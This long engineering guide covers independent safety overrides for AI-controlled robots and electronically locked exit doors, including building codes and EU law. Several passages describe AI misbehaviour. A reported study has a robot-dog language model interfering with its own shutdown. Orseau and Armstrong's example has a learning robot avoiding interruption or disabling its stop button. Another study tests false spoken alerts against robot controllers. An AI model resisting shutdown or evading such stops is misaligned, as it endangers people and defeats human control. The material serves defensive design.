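At 1 metre a second, with a reaction time of 50 milliseconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm travels 15 centimetres before it stops. At 2 metres a second, it travels 50 centimetres. A monitor that acts only when the arm crosses the line is therefore too late, and one with a fixed margin must set it for the highest speed.

The fallback's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can reliably recover the system. If engineers can prove only a small region, the decision module must take control from the AI early and often, even when the AI would have done nothing wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this problem on mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system has several fallback controllers and works out the safe region as conditions change.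 It remained safe when they introduced faults and when the high-performance controller was a model trained to imitate demonstrations. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long, so a designer who calculated a stopping distance from the average would have underestimated the module's delay.

How hard the fallback is to build depends on the safe state. Unlocking a door or braking an arm is simple, but a two-legged robot needs a second controller to keep its balance, and that controller is much harder to verify.

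Automatic return of control may suit a robot following a path, but it is dangerous once a person is involved. If the arm has stopped because a technician is inside the fence, a brief gap in the scanner signal should not give control back to the planner. A person should check the area and then return control from outside the fence.

### Watchdog timers

A decision module checks the commands that the AI controller sends, but a crashed controller may send none. To cover that case, a watchdog timer monitors a regular signal from the controller, called a heartbeat, and starts the fallback or cuts power when the signal stops. The timer needs its own hardware, because a watchdog program running on the controller's computer would stop working if that computer froze.

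Suppose the planner sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and the watchdog trips after three misses. The relay takes 20 milliseconds to open, and the brakes need 200 milliseconds to stop an arm moving at 1 metre a second. In the worst case, the planner crashes just after sending a heartbeat.

| Time since the last heartbeat | Event | Distance the arm has moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | First miss | 10 cm |
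| 200 ms | Second miss | 20 cm |
| 300 ms | Third miss, and the watchdog trips | 30 cm |
| 320 ms | The relay opens and braking starts | 32 cm |
| 520 ms | The arm stands still | 42 cm |

The arm covers 30 of the 42 centimetres before the watchdog trips, so stronger brakes would help less than a faster heartbeat. With a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds and the same limit of three missed beats, the arm would travel 18 centimetres in total. The calculation assumes that the arm keeps its speed until the watchdog trips. Some robot controls stop the arm sooner when they run out of targets, but the designer should test for this before relying on it.

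Tripping after a single miss would be quicker, but it would cause many needless stops. If the network loses one heartbeat in a thousand at random, a watchdog that trips on every miss stops the arm about every 100 seconds. One that waits for three misses in a row would trip falsely about once in three years, or more often in practice, because real networks tend to lose messages in bursts. Frequent false trips are a safety problem because they tempt staff to lengthen the timeout or disconnect the watchdog.

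The planning loop itself should send the heartbeat, because a separate background program may keep sending it after the loop has hung. The loop should send a new number at the end of each cycle so that the watchdog can also detect an old message repeating. A planner that is running normally but choosing the wrong movement still sends valid heartbeats, so the watchdog covers two of the six events in the designer's worksheet, the crash and the loss of the network, but not the wrong command.

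The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that neither losing nor regaining a connection lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command. The arm should therefore stay where it is when the planner's heartbeat returns, until someone restarts it. If the office panel loses its heartbeat, it should discard the last "lock" command and control entry from the outside on a fixed timetable, while people can still open the door from the inside.

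### Command priority and write access

The wiring can enforce the order of priority. In the office, the current for a magnetic lock can pass in series through the contacts of the release button, the fire-alarm relay and the panel relay, so that opening any one of them releases the door. The AI controller can signal the panel to close its own relay, but no command can close a contact that a person or the fire alarm has opened. The same arrangement works for the robot's motor supply, with the emergency stop and gate switch wired in series.

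The release button overrides the "lock" command only while its contact stays open. If the button springs back while the command is still active, the magnet will engage again, perhaps as the next person reaches the door. The release therefore needs a latching circuit that keeps the magnet off after the button springs back, and neither the AI controller nor the panel should be able to reset that circuit.

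The AI controller can safely read much more than it can write:

| Item | AI controller may | AI controller must not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and release logic | Read its status | Edit, disable or reload it |
| Alarms | Raise one | Silence, cancel or downgrade one |
| Released door | Report that it needs a reset | Re-lock it |
| Speed and position limits | Plan within them | Widen them |
| Event log | Add entries | Delete or alter entries |

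Information about the safety system can make the AI controller work better. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. This does not weaken the safe controller's independence, as long as it never waits for a reply.

Restricting an AI controller's permissions does little if it can log in as somebody else. A language-model agent with the building administrator's account can do anything the administrator can, including uploading a new program to the door panels. The agent should have its own account that can only send requests, and the safety controller should accept program changes only while someone on site holds a key switch in the programming position. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model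 controlling a robot dog interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials.

Some write access is indirect. An AI controller that manages electricity use may be able to switch off the circuit that feeds a gate sensor. One that adjusts the cameras may change the picture a person detector relies on. One that can message staff may tell a guard that an alarm was false and ask for a reset. The guard needs a way to check this without the AI, such as looking at the door or at an indicator wired to the alarm.

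European law supports keeping the override strictly separate from the AI. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Including operators is sensible, because a manual override that lets a person stop a robot arm should not also let them raise its maximum speed. A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must record any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

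### Spoken warnings to language-model robots

A person who sees a voice-controlled robot about to hit someone will probably shout. If the robot passes speech to a language model as text, the model has to interpret the warning before the robot stops.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), a University of Haifa preprint, examined this with simulated decisions. Four vision-language models, which take in both images and text, were given a picture of a household scene, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech that sometimes contained a false safety alert. Each model then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping. The study compared seven system prompts, or sets of standing instructions: an undefended baseline that trusted audio, and six that asked the model to be more careful, for example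 by comparing speech with the camera image.

At baseline, the most effective false alerts made the models halt the robot in an average of 67.6 per cent of trials. An instruction to treat all audio as unreliable cut this to 11.7 per cent, but every model's response rate to genuine hazards then fell below 7 per cent. Fewer halts did not always mean more useful work. Under the same instruction, one model halted in only 10 per cent of trials but did something unproductive in 98 per cent, 31.5 percentage points more than without a false alert. It mostly acknowledged the message instead of continuing its task. None of the seven prompts achieved both resistance to false alerts and response to real hazards.

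These were simulated choices in household scenes, with no physical robot, and more capable models might do better. But a true warning and a false one can use the same words, and the transcript may contain nothing that distinguishes them. A more capable model would still face this problem, and better wording cannot remove it. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and classifiers outside the language model, but they tested neither.

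Speech can be an extra way to request a stop, but it should not be the override, and it should never cancel a stop. The emergency stop and the scanner should act through the safety controller, without the model interpreting their signals. How readily the robot responds to speech then matters mainly for production, because the protection the designer relies on does not depend on it. People near a voice-controlled robot still need to know not to rely on speech to stop it, so the robot should have an obvious stop button within reach and a sign telling them to use it.

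### Why an interruption should not count as a penalty

An AI controller that keeps learning while in use can learn from being overridden. Many learning systems adjust their behaviour to maximise reward, a number that the designer assigns to good results. Stopping the work reduces the reward the system collects, so it may learn to avoid being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how shutdowns can change what an AI learns. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, leaving it with no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designer set no penalty for interruptions.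 A penalty of c for each interruption would lower the average further, to 0.5 − 0.5c. In a worse case, the robot could learn to disable the shutdown button.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour, and to have the robot learn as though no interruption will ever happen again. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

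r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and "max" selects the best action available in the next situation, s′. If a person forces the robot to stop in that next situation, this estimate does not change, because the rule uses the best available action and not the one the robot took. A related method called Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken, including a forced stop. Frequent stops therefore lower the value of whatever the robot was doing before them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a modified form of Sarsa can be too.

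One condition is that, while the robot is learning, an interruption must sometimes fail to take effect, so that the robot can still explore the situations in which people tend to stop it. The chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards certainty only over time. A factory cannot meet this condition with its actual stop button, because an emergency stop has to work the first time. The authors warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data instead may introduce a bias of its own.

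A company still wants its AI controller to learn from mistakes. If office staff keep pressing the release button at lunchtime, the model should learn that its lock commands were wrong. A reviewer can label those commands as errors, and the developers can train the model on the labels. The number of button presses should not enter the reward, because a model can reduce that number by locking the door when nobody is near enough to press the button.

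### AI that detects people

AI can still contribute to safety when the override is independent of it. A typical laser scanner monitors a flat plane near the floor and cannot distinguish a technician from a pallet. A camera with a learned model may recognise someone leaning over the plane or crouching behind the conveyor. The safety controller can combine the two with a simple rule that stops the arm if the scanner detects something, the camera model detects a person, or the camera model's heartbeat signal is missing.

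This rule lets the model add a stop but never remove one. If the model misses a person, the scanner still protects them, and if it mistakes a coat for a person, the factory loses a few seconds of production. *Synergistic Simplex* applies a related idea to perception, pairing a learned system with a cooperating safety system.

Pressure to weaken this independence usually starts with the scanner's false stops. A production manager may ask why the arm should halt for a pallet when the camera model can identify it as one. But if the model can cancel the scanner's signal, the arm stops only when both devices signal a stop, instead of when either does. A person the model misses is then unprotected, even though the scanner detected them. Replacing the scanner with the camera also leaves that person unprotected, because the stopping logic, however reliable, receives no signal to act on. In both cases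 the model has become part of the safety function, so the designer needs evidence of how often it misses people, which is harder to obtain than for a scanner.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) makes the same distinction. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The fenced arm with an ordinary scanner belongs to the conventional group, while a camera model that can cancel the scanner is AI inside the safety function. As a Technical Report, TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

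A series called TS 22440 is meant to go further. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses of AI, and the project began in February 2025. BSI, the British standards body, says the work also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts can change, so a buyer whose supplier claims to follow TS 22440 should ask which part and which version.

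### What European law requires, and the dispute over it

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of the categories involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the outside body must assess only the learned system.

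A planner that performs no safety function falls outside both categories, so manufacturers have a legal as well as a technical incentive to keep their stopping logic conventional. However, the boundary is unclear because the Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning after installation clearly seems to qualify. If the developer trains the detector once and then freezes it, the manufacturer should ask an assessment body before assuming that it does not qualify.

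The European Union also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that may foreseeably arise as a self-evolving machine changes in the ways its maker intended. Such a machine must be correctable at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and those records must remain available for a year.

According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union moved the requirements for AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation because the two laws might overlap and because machinery's specific character calls for its own rules. EUROGIP explains that manufacturers should therefore need one conformity assessment instead of two. The requirements that the Commission adds must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, and keep the level of protection consistent with that Act. Until AI standards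 exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that workers may now wait until August 2028 for protections whose details nobody yet knows. It says standards cannot fill the gap because they describe how to meet legal requirements but cannot create them. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported emergency braking on a forklift.

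The complaint about delay applies more to another part of the same amendment, which postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Those rules would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed under the Act. Moving machinery out of the Act adds uncertainty about what the new rules will contain. The fear about definitions also looks overstated for the forklift. The AI Act now defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them, and emergency braking appears to meet both tests. A supplier might still call its product "driver assistance", since the preamble says that AI intended solely to assist users does not fulfil a safety function.

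The confederation has a stronger point about records. In its example, the forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why. The Machinery Regulation would require some of the relevant data to be recorded, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives the driver no access. An employer that wants to investigate its own near misses should therefore secure access to the safety system's records in the purchase contract.

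## Designing the release of a locked exit door

The best release for an exit door is a lever or push bar on the inside that pulls back the latch mechanically. The person's hand supplies the force, so the release works even if the AI controller freezes, a command is wrong or a battery dies. A designer needs a specific reason to use anything else, such as a ward whose patients might walk into traffic, or an all-glass door with no room for a latch. American codes then allow several arrangements in which an electric lock holds the door shut against people leaving, but each adds parts that have to work before anyone can get out.

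### A handle that needs no power

According to iDigHardware, the model codes treat a door whose inside handle always opens it as a "normal locking arrangement", even when an electric lock controls entry. The door must meet the same rules as one with an ordinary key lock. People must be able to open it from the inside without a key, a tool, special knowledge or effort, and without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist. The handle must be 34 to 48 inches (86 to 122 cm) above the floor, and one operation must unlatch the door.

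According to iDigHardware (2026), the International Building Code (IBC) does not require this kind of lock to be connected to a fire alarm, or the building to have one, because the lock does not stop people from leaving. Some inspectors still ask for more. In a comment on that article, a reader complained of repeatedly having to add a motion sensor, an exit button and a fail-safe lock to doors whose handles already opened freely. But if the added lock is a magnet, the handle may no longer open the door by itself.

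A later security upgrade can have the same effect. The IBC requires that a single motion in one direction release every latch and lock on almost all exit doors, as iDigHardware notes in a post on the 2027 edition. Before relying on the lever, an inspector should check for a magnet along the top of the frame and a powered bolt near the floor.

An AI controller may hold a latch withdrawn for hours so that a busy door swings freely, but a fire door has to latch to stay shut against a fire. iDigHardware therefore recommends connecting a fire door's lock to the fire alarm, so that the latch springs back out when the alarm goes off. People can still leave, because the inside handle still withdraws the latch.

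Where a crowd may press against the door, the International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) requires panic hardware, a bar or pad that unlatches the door when someone pushes it. The part people push must span at least half the width of the door and release the latch at a force of no more than 15 pounds (67 newtons). The code also requires panic hardware for some rooms that rarely hold a crowd, including battery rooms and modular data centres.

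### Five arrangements for an electric lock

Concern about software control of exits is older than AI. Access Hardware's *International Building Code Excerpts* (2014) traces the IBC's first rules for magnetic locks to codes of the 1980s and 1990s, and notes that control of door hardware "by computers and software" raised more worries about escape. The table gives section numbers for the arrangements the codes now allow, and includes the free handle for comparison.

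| Arrangement | IBC, 2024 | NFPA 101 | Who can open the door from inside in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free handle or bar | 1010.2.9 | 7.2.1.5.3 | Anyone, at once |
| Release by door hardware | 1010.2.10 | 7.2.1.6.3 (2021 edition) | Anyone, by working the handle or bar |
| Release by sensor | 1010.2.11 | 7.2.1.6.2 | Anyone, by approaching or pressing a button |
| Delayed egress | 1010.2.12 | 7.2.1.6.1 | Anyone, after a wait |
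| Controlled egress | 1010.2.13 | 18/19.2.2.2.5 | Clinical staff |
| Lift lobby | 1010.2.14 | 7.2.1.6.4 | Someone with access to the tenant's space, or at a remote switch |

The section numbers differ between editions, so a designer should cite the edition along with the number. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* was due in mid-October 2026.

Release by sensor is the most common arrangement for a magnetic lock. A detector on the inside responds to someone approaching and the lock lets go. The IBC sets these conditions:

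- The lock releases on a signal from the sensor, and also if the sensor, the lock or the locking system loses power.
- A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" is within easy reach, 40 to 48 inches (102 to 122 cm) above the floor and within 5 feet (1.5 m) of the door.
- Pressing the button directly interrupts power to the lock, independently of other electronics, and the lock stays released for at least 30 seconds.
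- If the building has a fire alarm, sprinklers or fire detection, their activation releases the lock until someone resets the fire alarm.
- Emergency lighting covers the inside of the door.

NFPA 101 has almost the same conditions, but it also requires shops that use these locks to have sprinklers or fire detection throughout. The IBC prohibits sensor release in high-hazard buildings. According to iDigHardware (2022), the 2024 edition also prohibits it on doors that need panic hardware. A magnet on one of those doors therefore has to release when someone pushes the bar.

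A company that already has cameras may want to use its person-detecting model as the approach sensor. The rule on loss of power then gives little protection, because the model can freeze or fail to detect someone without losing power. In that case, the button is the only release at the door that the model cannot affect.

In release by door hardware, the lever, push bar or touch-sensitive bar contains a switch. Operating the hardware directly interrupts the lock's power and frees the door immediately. It must be obvious how to operate the hardware in any lighting, and people must be able to do so with one hand. The lock must also release if the power fails, but the model codes don't require a separate button or a fire alarm connection.

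For a door under AI control, a switch in the lever is usually better than an approach sensor, because people make the same movement in an emergency as on any other day. If the door has both a magnet and a latch, turning the lever releases both. Without the switch, someone may have to press a wall button to release the magnet and then turn the lever to withdraw the latch. A reader asked iDigHardware whether that two-step arrangement would be acceptable on a park toilet with a sensor-released magnet. The site's author thought it probably would be, but warned that the codes do not address the case and a local official might disagree.

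Every special arrangement also needs locks certified by a testing body. Woestman (2022), in *E52-21*, proposed accepting the standard UL 1034 as an alternative to UL 294 for four of the arrangements, and the 2024 IBC adopted the change. Certification covers the lock or control unit as a product, not the installer's wiring of the exit button.

### Delayed exits

A delayed egress lock holds the door for 15 seconds after someone tries to leave, or 30 seconds if the local code official approves. Shops use these locks against theft, and care homes use them to give staff time to reach a resident who is wandering off. The sequence is:

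1. Someone pushes the bar or the door for up to 3 seconds.
2. An alarm sounds at the door and an irreversible countdown begins.
3. The lock releases after 15 or 30 seconds, and the next push opens the door.
4. The delay stays off until someone rearms it by hand.

Starting the countdown takes at most 15 pounds of force. This limit comes from BHMA's *A156.24*, the American product standard for these locks. The IBC's 2021 clause on delayed egress gives no figure, but iDigHardware (2026) gives the same limit for both the IBC and NFPA codes. BHMA describes the countdown as starting after the initial push, so a person may wait 18 seconds in all, or 33 with the longer delay. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *2020 fire code Section 1010 Doors* allows no more than one second of pushing before the countdown starts.

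The lock must allow immediate exit when sprinklers or automatic fire detection operate, or when it loses power, and the building must have one of those fire systems throughout. NFPA 101 is more precise about detection, requiring release after no more than one heat detector or two smoke detectors activate. A manual fire alarm, which people pull or press on the wall, need not release the lock. A reader of iDigHardware's article pointed out that a shoplifter could otherwise use the alarm to skip the delay. But an employee who sees a fire and raises the alarm by hand may still have to wait for the door to open.

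The IBC generally allows one delayed lock on any route out. Some care and detention buildings may have two, with a combined delay of no more than 30 seconds. NFPA 101 sets no limit for most kinds of building, so three 15-second locks in a row could hold someone for 54 seconds. The IBC also requires a way to switch off the delay from the fire command centre, which NFPA 101's section on these locks does not. Unlike either code, New York City bars delayed locks from factories, according to the text published by American Legal Publishing, so a robot workshop design that passes elsewhere may be illegal there.

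The condition an AI controller is most likely to break is that the release must be "irreversible." If a shop's camera model classifies the person at the door as a thief, it can send a guard but must not pause or restart the countdown. The AI should not rearm the lock afterwards either, because the codes require a person to do this. iDigHardware explains that manual rearming gives security staff a chance to find out why someone tried to leave and whether it is safe to restore the delay.

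### Doors that the people inside cannot release

Controlled egress, used mostly in dementia wards, keeps a door locked to patients until staff or the fire system release it. The IBC allows this only in care units where patients' clinical needs require containment. The doors must unlock when sprinklers or smoke detection activate, when power is lost, and when someone operates a switch at a nursing station or similar place that directly cuts the current to the lock. Occupants must not have to pass through more than one such door before reaching an exit. The emergency plan must describe how to unlock the doors, and all clinical staff must have the means to do so.

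The automatic releases, the switch and the limit of one door do not apply to psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas that need to restrain or contain patients. A dementia unit that qualifies may therefore keep its doors locked through a fire alarm and a power cut, so that only staff can release them. This keeps confused patients from going out into the street during a false alarm. But two night nurses may have to move twenty patients through a door that opens only while one of the nurses attends to it. Before using this exception, managers should work out whether the night shift can evacuate the ward.

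If the nurses' cards work through the same access controller as the lock, a controller crash disables every card at once. A key switch in the lock's power supply works without the controller, and staff should carry its key along with their cards.

Lift lobbies leave people even more dependent on others. Earlier editions of the IBC required a free way out of every lobby, which often meant letting visitors walk through a tenant's office to reach the stairs. The 2024 edition allows a fail-safe lock on the office door instead. The building must have sprinklers and a fire alarm, and the lobby needs smoke detection, emergency lighting and a two-way link to call for help. The fire alarm unlocks the door unless someone triggered the alarm by hand, and loss of power or a remote switch also unlocks it. NFPA 101 requires the link to be staffed constantly by people who can help, and its chapter on high-rises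 does not allow this arrangement in new ones.

Someone who steps out of the lift on the wrong floor late at night may be unable to leave if the lift then breaks down. They can get out only by talking to whoever answers their call. A person should answer that call, not a chatbot, because if the AI controller has locked the floor by mistake, a language model connected to the same building system may repeat the controller's error to the caller.

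People on the stairs may also need to get back onto a floor through a locked stairwell door. Under the 2024 IBC, a door locked on the stair side must unlock on a signal from the fire command centre or main entrance, on a fire alarm if the building has one, and on loss of power. A designer objected on iDigHardware that this would let one tenant's staff into another's offices, which the site confirmed.

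The 2027 IBC adds rules for control vestibules, small spaces between two doors where opening one locks the other. Laboratories and data centres use them. If one door fails to close, the other stays locked and can trap people. iDigHardware (2025) reports that the new rules require an override switch on the exit side of each door. The switch must directly cut power to the locks for at least 30 seconds, independently of the other electronics. In an office building, no more than ten people may depend on such a vestibule. Until a city adopts the new edition, its officials have to judge each vestibule individually, and a designer can offer these rules as a starting point.

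### European standards

European product standards also treat mechanical hardware and electric locks separately. EN 179 covers emergency exit devices with a lever handle or push pad, for doors whose users know the building. EN 1125 covers panic devices with a horizontal bar, for places where people may not know the exits and may panic. EN 13637 covers electrically controlled exit systems, including those with a delay, and is the standard to consult if an AI controller can keep the door locked when people try to leave.

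The choice between EN 179 and EN 1125 depends on who the designer expects to be inside. An office may hold only staff by day and a hundred guests at an evening event. The designer should choose an EN 1125 push bar to suit the guests, because the staff can use it just as easily.

### The circuit of a magnetic lock

The code's phrase "direct interruption of power" calls for the series wiring described earlier, in which the magnet's current passes through the release button itself. In a simple version, the loop runs:

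24-volt supply → fire-alarm relay → exit button → access controller's relay → magnet → back to the supply

Each device between the supply and the magnet has a pair of contacts, and opening any one pair releases the door. To admit a cardholder, the controller opens its contacts for a few seconds and then closes them.

Wiring the exit button only to an input on the access controller is the wrong design, because the door then unlocks only if the controller's program reads the input, applies its rules and opens the relay. If the program has frozen with the relay closed, the magnet keeps the door locked.

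An exit button with two separate sets of contacts can break the lock's current with one set and signal the controller with the other, so the software can log the exit and avoid a false break-in alarm. To check the wiring, an inspector can bridge the controller's relay contacts with a temporary wire, so that the controller cannot release the lock, and then press the button. If the door stays locked, the button only sends the controller a request to unlock and does not break the current itself. The inspector must remove the wire afterwards, or the controller will be unable to let anyone in.

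Most faults in the loop release the door, but not all of them:

| Fault | Effect at the door |
|---|---|
| A wire in the loop breaks | The magnet releases |
| The controller freezes with its relay closed | The magnet holds until the button or fire alarm breaks the loop |
| The button's contacts stick together | The button does nothing, but the fire alarm still works |
| A stray wire joins the supply directly to the magnet | Neither the button nor the fire alarm works |
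| A backup battery feeds the magnet from beyond the button | Neither the button nor the fire alarm works |

A backup battery should feed the loop at its start, so that every set of contacts can interrupt it. It is less clear whether a lock should have its own battery, because the codes require release on "loss of power" without specifying whether that means the mains or every source. iDigHardware advises against a separate battery for the locks and prefers one backup source for both the locks and the fire alarm. The door then stays locked when only the mains fail, but the alarm still has power and can release it.

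If the access controller times the 30 seconds, the release again depends on the software. A separate timer relay can time them instead, as can a button with a small air-driven timer that holds its contacts apart. If one person passes through each second, about 30 can leave before somebody has to press the button again. A latching release avoids this limit by keeping the magnet off until a person resets it. However, a magnet cannot lock a door from one side only, so anyone outside can walk in until staff arrive.

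### Frozen software and undetected smoke

Suppose an access controller froze at seven in the evening with its relay closed. At twenty past, a printer begins to smoulder. The mains are on and no detector has triggered, but an employee smells smoke and goes to the door. Whether it opens depends on the arrangement:

| Door | What the employee can do |
|---|---|
| Free handle or bar | Open it at once |
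| Release by door hardware | Open it at once, because the switch breaks the magnet's current |
| Release by sensor | Press the exit button; the approach sensor works only if it bypasses the frozen controller |
| Delayed egress | Push and wait up to 18 seconds, provided the timer is separate from the frozen software |
| Controlled egress | Find someone with a key that works without the controller, or use the nursing-station switch |
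| Lift lobby | Call for help and wait for someone to use the remote switch |

The answers assume that the installer followed the code. If the exit button only sends a request to the controller, the sensor-release door stays locked too, and an employee who has used it every day for a year will have had no warning.

The approach sensor is the least certain entry. The IBC requires the sensor to unlock the door but, unlike the button, does not require it to break the lock's current directly. Many designers will reasonably connect the sensor to the controller, which needs a signal when someone is leaving, but in this example that connection makes the sensor useless.

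Setting off the fire alarm by hand may help the employee get out. The building's fire alarm must normally unlock a sensor-release door, though the designer should check how the adopted edition of the code treats manual alarms. At a delayed-exit door the employee may still have to wait, and a manual alarm need not unlock a door in a lift lobby. Cutting power to the lock would release the door only if the employee could reach the right switch and no backup battery took over.

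The smoke may reach a detector a few minutes later, and the fire system will then release most of these doors through its own relay. The arrangements differ in what happens during those few minutes. Survivors' accounts of the Lucknow fire suggest how much that time can matter, although nobody has confirmed what the gate there did.

For a delayed exit, the designer can remove uncertainty about whether the countdown will finish by keeping the timer inside the lock or in a separate unit at the door. If the building software runs the countdown, it may freeze partway through and leave the door locked, even though the code requires the release process to be "irreversible".

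### Hidden releases in cars

Cars with electric door handles provide evidence of what happens when people cannot find the manual release. In a Tesla, passengers normally press an electronic button to open a front door from inside. A mechanical lever near the window switches works if the car loses power, but passengers may not know about it, as Kovac (2026) points out in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*.

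Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, to investigate the 2022 Model 3. He said that his doors' electronic controls failed after a head-on crash and that the car caught fire. He could not find the manual release, so he climbed into the back and got out through a rear window. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that the release is "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate during an emergency".

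NHTSA denied his petition on 24 July 2026, saying that the issues he raised did not indicate a likely safety defect. NHTSA's notice shows that he had also claimed a breach of the existing federal standard, which covers locks, latches and hinges but not the location or labelling of emergency releases. The agency accepted a separate petition for a new rule on door releases, and Electrek quotes the agency's warning that a concealed release could stop people getting out after a crash or fire. Accepting the petition only starts the rulemaking process. A safety campaigner told Kovac that some vehicle rules have taken up to 15 years, though a bill in Congress could speed this one up.

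NHTSA has also been investigating about 174,000 Model Y cars since September 2025. wallstreet-online's *Teslas Türgriff-Problem* reported in late October 2026 that the cars' doors could not be opened from outside when the battery was weak. Parents had told the agency of children trapped in the back seat. According to Tesla's manual, some Model Ys have no manual release for the rear doors, so better labelling would not help children trapped in those cars.

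China's market regulator has gone further, announcing a recall of 2,975,910 Teslas in August 2026, according to Wiredesk's *US safety regulators probe Tesla Model Y door handle entrapment reports* (2026). Several Chinese makers also recalled cars. wallstreet-online reports that Tesla conceded in the recall that the emergency release was hard to recognise and operate. That admission is stronger evidence than Clouse's account, because a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

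Bloomberg counted at least 15 people who died in crashes in which occupants or rescuers could not open a Tesla's doors, but the count does not show how many of them a visible release would have saved. Some may have been unconscious or too badly hurt to use any handle, and rescuers outside could not have used an inside lever. After a Model Y burned in South Korea in 2024, three official reports left it unclear why the door had stayed shut. However, experts concluded that two young people killed in the back of a Model S in a 2022 crash in Germany could still have been rescued if the doors had worked.

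These cases are relevant to buildings because of habit, although nothing here suggests that AI kept the car doors shut. A passenger presses the electronic button on every journey and may never touch the lever, so the lever is unfamiliar when it is needed. Similarly, people who use a door with an approach sensor may go years without noticing the exit button on the wall, because the lock releases as they walk up. A lever or push bar on a building door avoids this problem because everybody who uses the door practises the emergency release.

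### Placing and marking the release

A button can meet the codes' dimensions and still be badly placed. It can be within 5 feet of the door but on a side wall, behind an open cupboard door or above a photocopier. The IBC also requires "ready access" to the button, which an inspector can test by approaching in a wheelchair or measuring whether one would fit. The best place is beside the door's opening edge, where people already reach for a handle.

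In the dark, a release on the door itself is easier to find than a button on the wall. Someone who cannot see can sweep a hand across the door and find a bar that covers half its width, but to find a small wall button they need to know that it exists and which side of the door it is on. Smoke makes this worse because it gathers under the ceiling and forces people down towards the floor, where a button at 48 inches may be above the head of someone crawling. Emergency lighting helps in a power cut, but less in thick smoke, so a wall button should stick out from the wall and feel different from the light switches around it.

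A delayed exit door needs more explanation than other doors because it seems locked to someone who pushes it. The code requires a sign reading "PUSH UNTIL ALARM SOUNDS. DOOR CAN BE OPENED IN 15 SECONDS", with a longer time in place of 15 seconds where an official has approved one. The IBC requires the sign to be above the hardware and within 12 inches of it. NFPA 101 requires letters at least an inch high on a contrasting background.

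A visitor who cannot read English may push once, feel no movement and turn back into the building, unaware that the countdown will continue and release the lock without more pushing. A deaf person may not hear the alarm, and a blind person cannot read the sign. Some products speak the countdown aloud, according to iDigHardware, and a designer can add a light that changes when the door unlocks. Where many visitors would miss all of these cues, a door that opens at once and sounds an alarm is safer than one with a delay.

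The force needed to open the door should be checked once the door is finished. The 15-pound limit on panic hardware covers releasing the latch, but the person also has to swing the door against its closer, and sometimes against air pressure from a smoke-control fan. Adding a powered opener does not fix a door that is too heavy to push by hand.

Hospitals often like touchless exit switches, which respond to a wave of the hand, for hygiene. These switches can also suit people who find buttons hard to press. But a touchless switch has its own electronics, which may fail while its contacts are still closed, leaving the door locked. A designer who wants one should use it for everyday exits and keep a mechanical button, wired into the magnet's supply, beside it.

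## Automated lockdown that does not lock people in

A lever that always opens an exit protects people from a lock that closes by mistake. In a lockdown, when one command locks many doors at once in response to a threat, people may also need to get into a room, and an inside lever does not help someone left in the corridor. American schools have bought much of the equipment needed to automate lockdowns. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a spring survey in which 25 per cent of school leaders reported AI monitoring of security cameras and 17 per cent digital or biometric locks. At most 157 people answered that question, and the figures do not show how many schools let the cameras control the locks.

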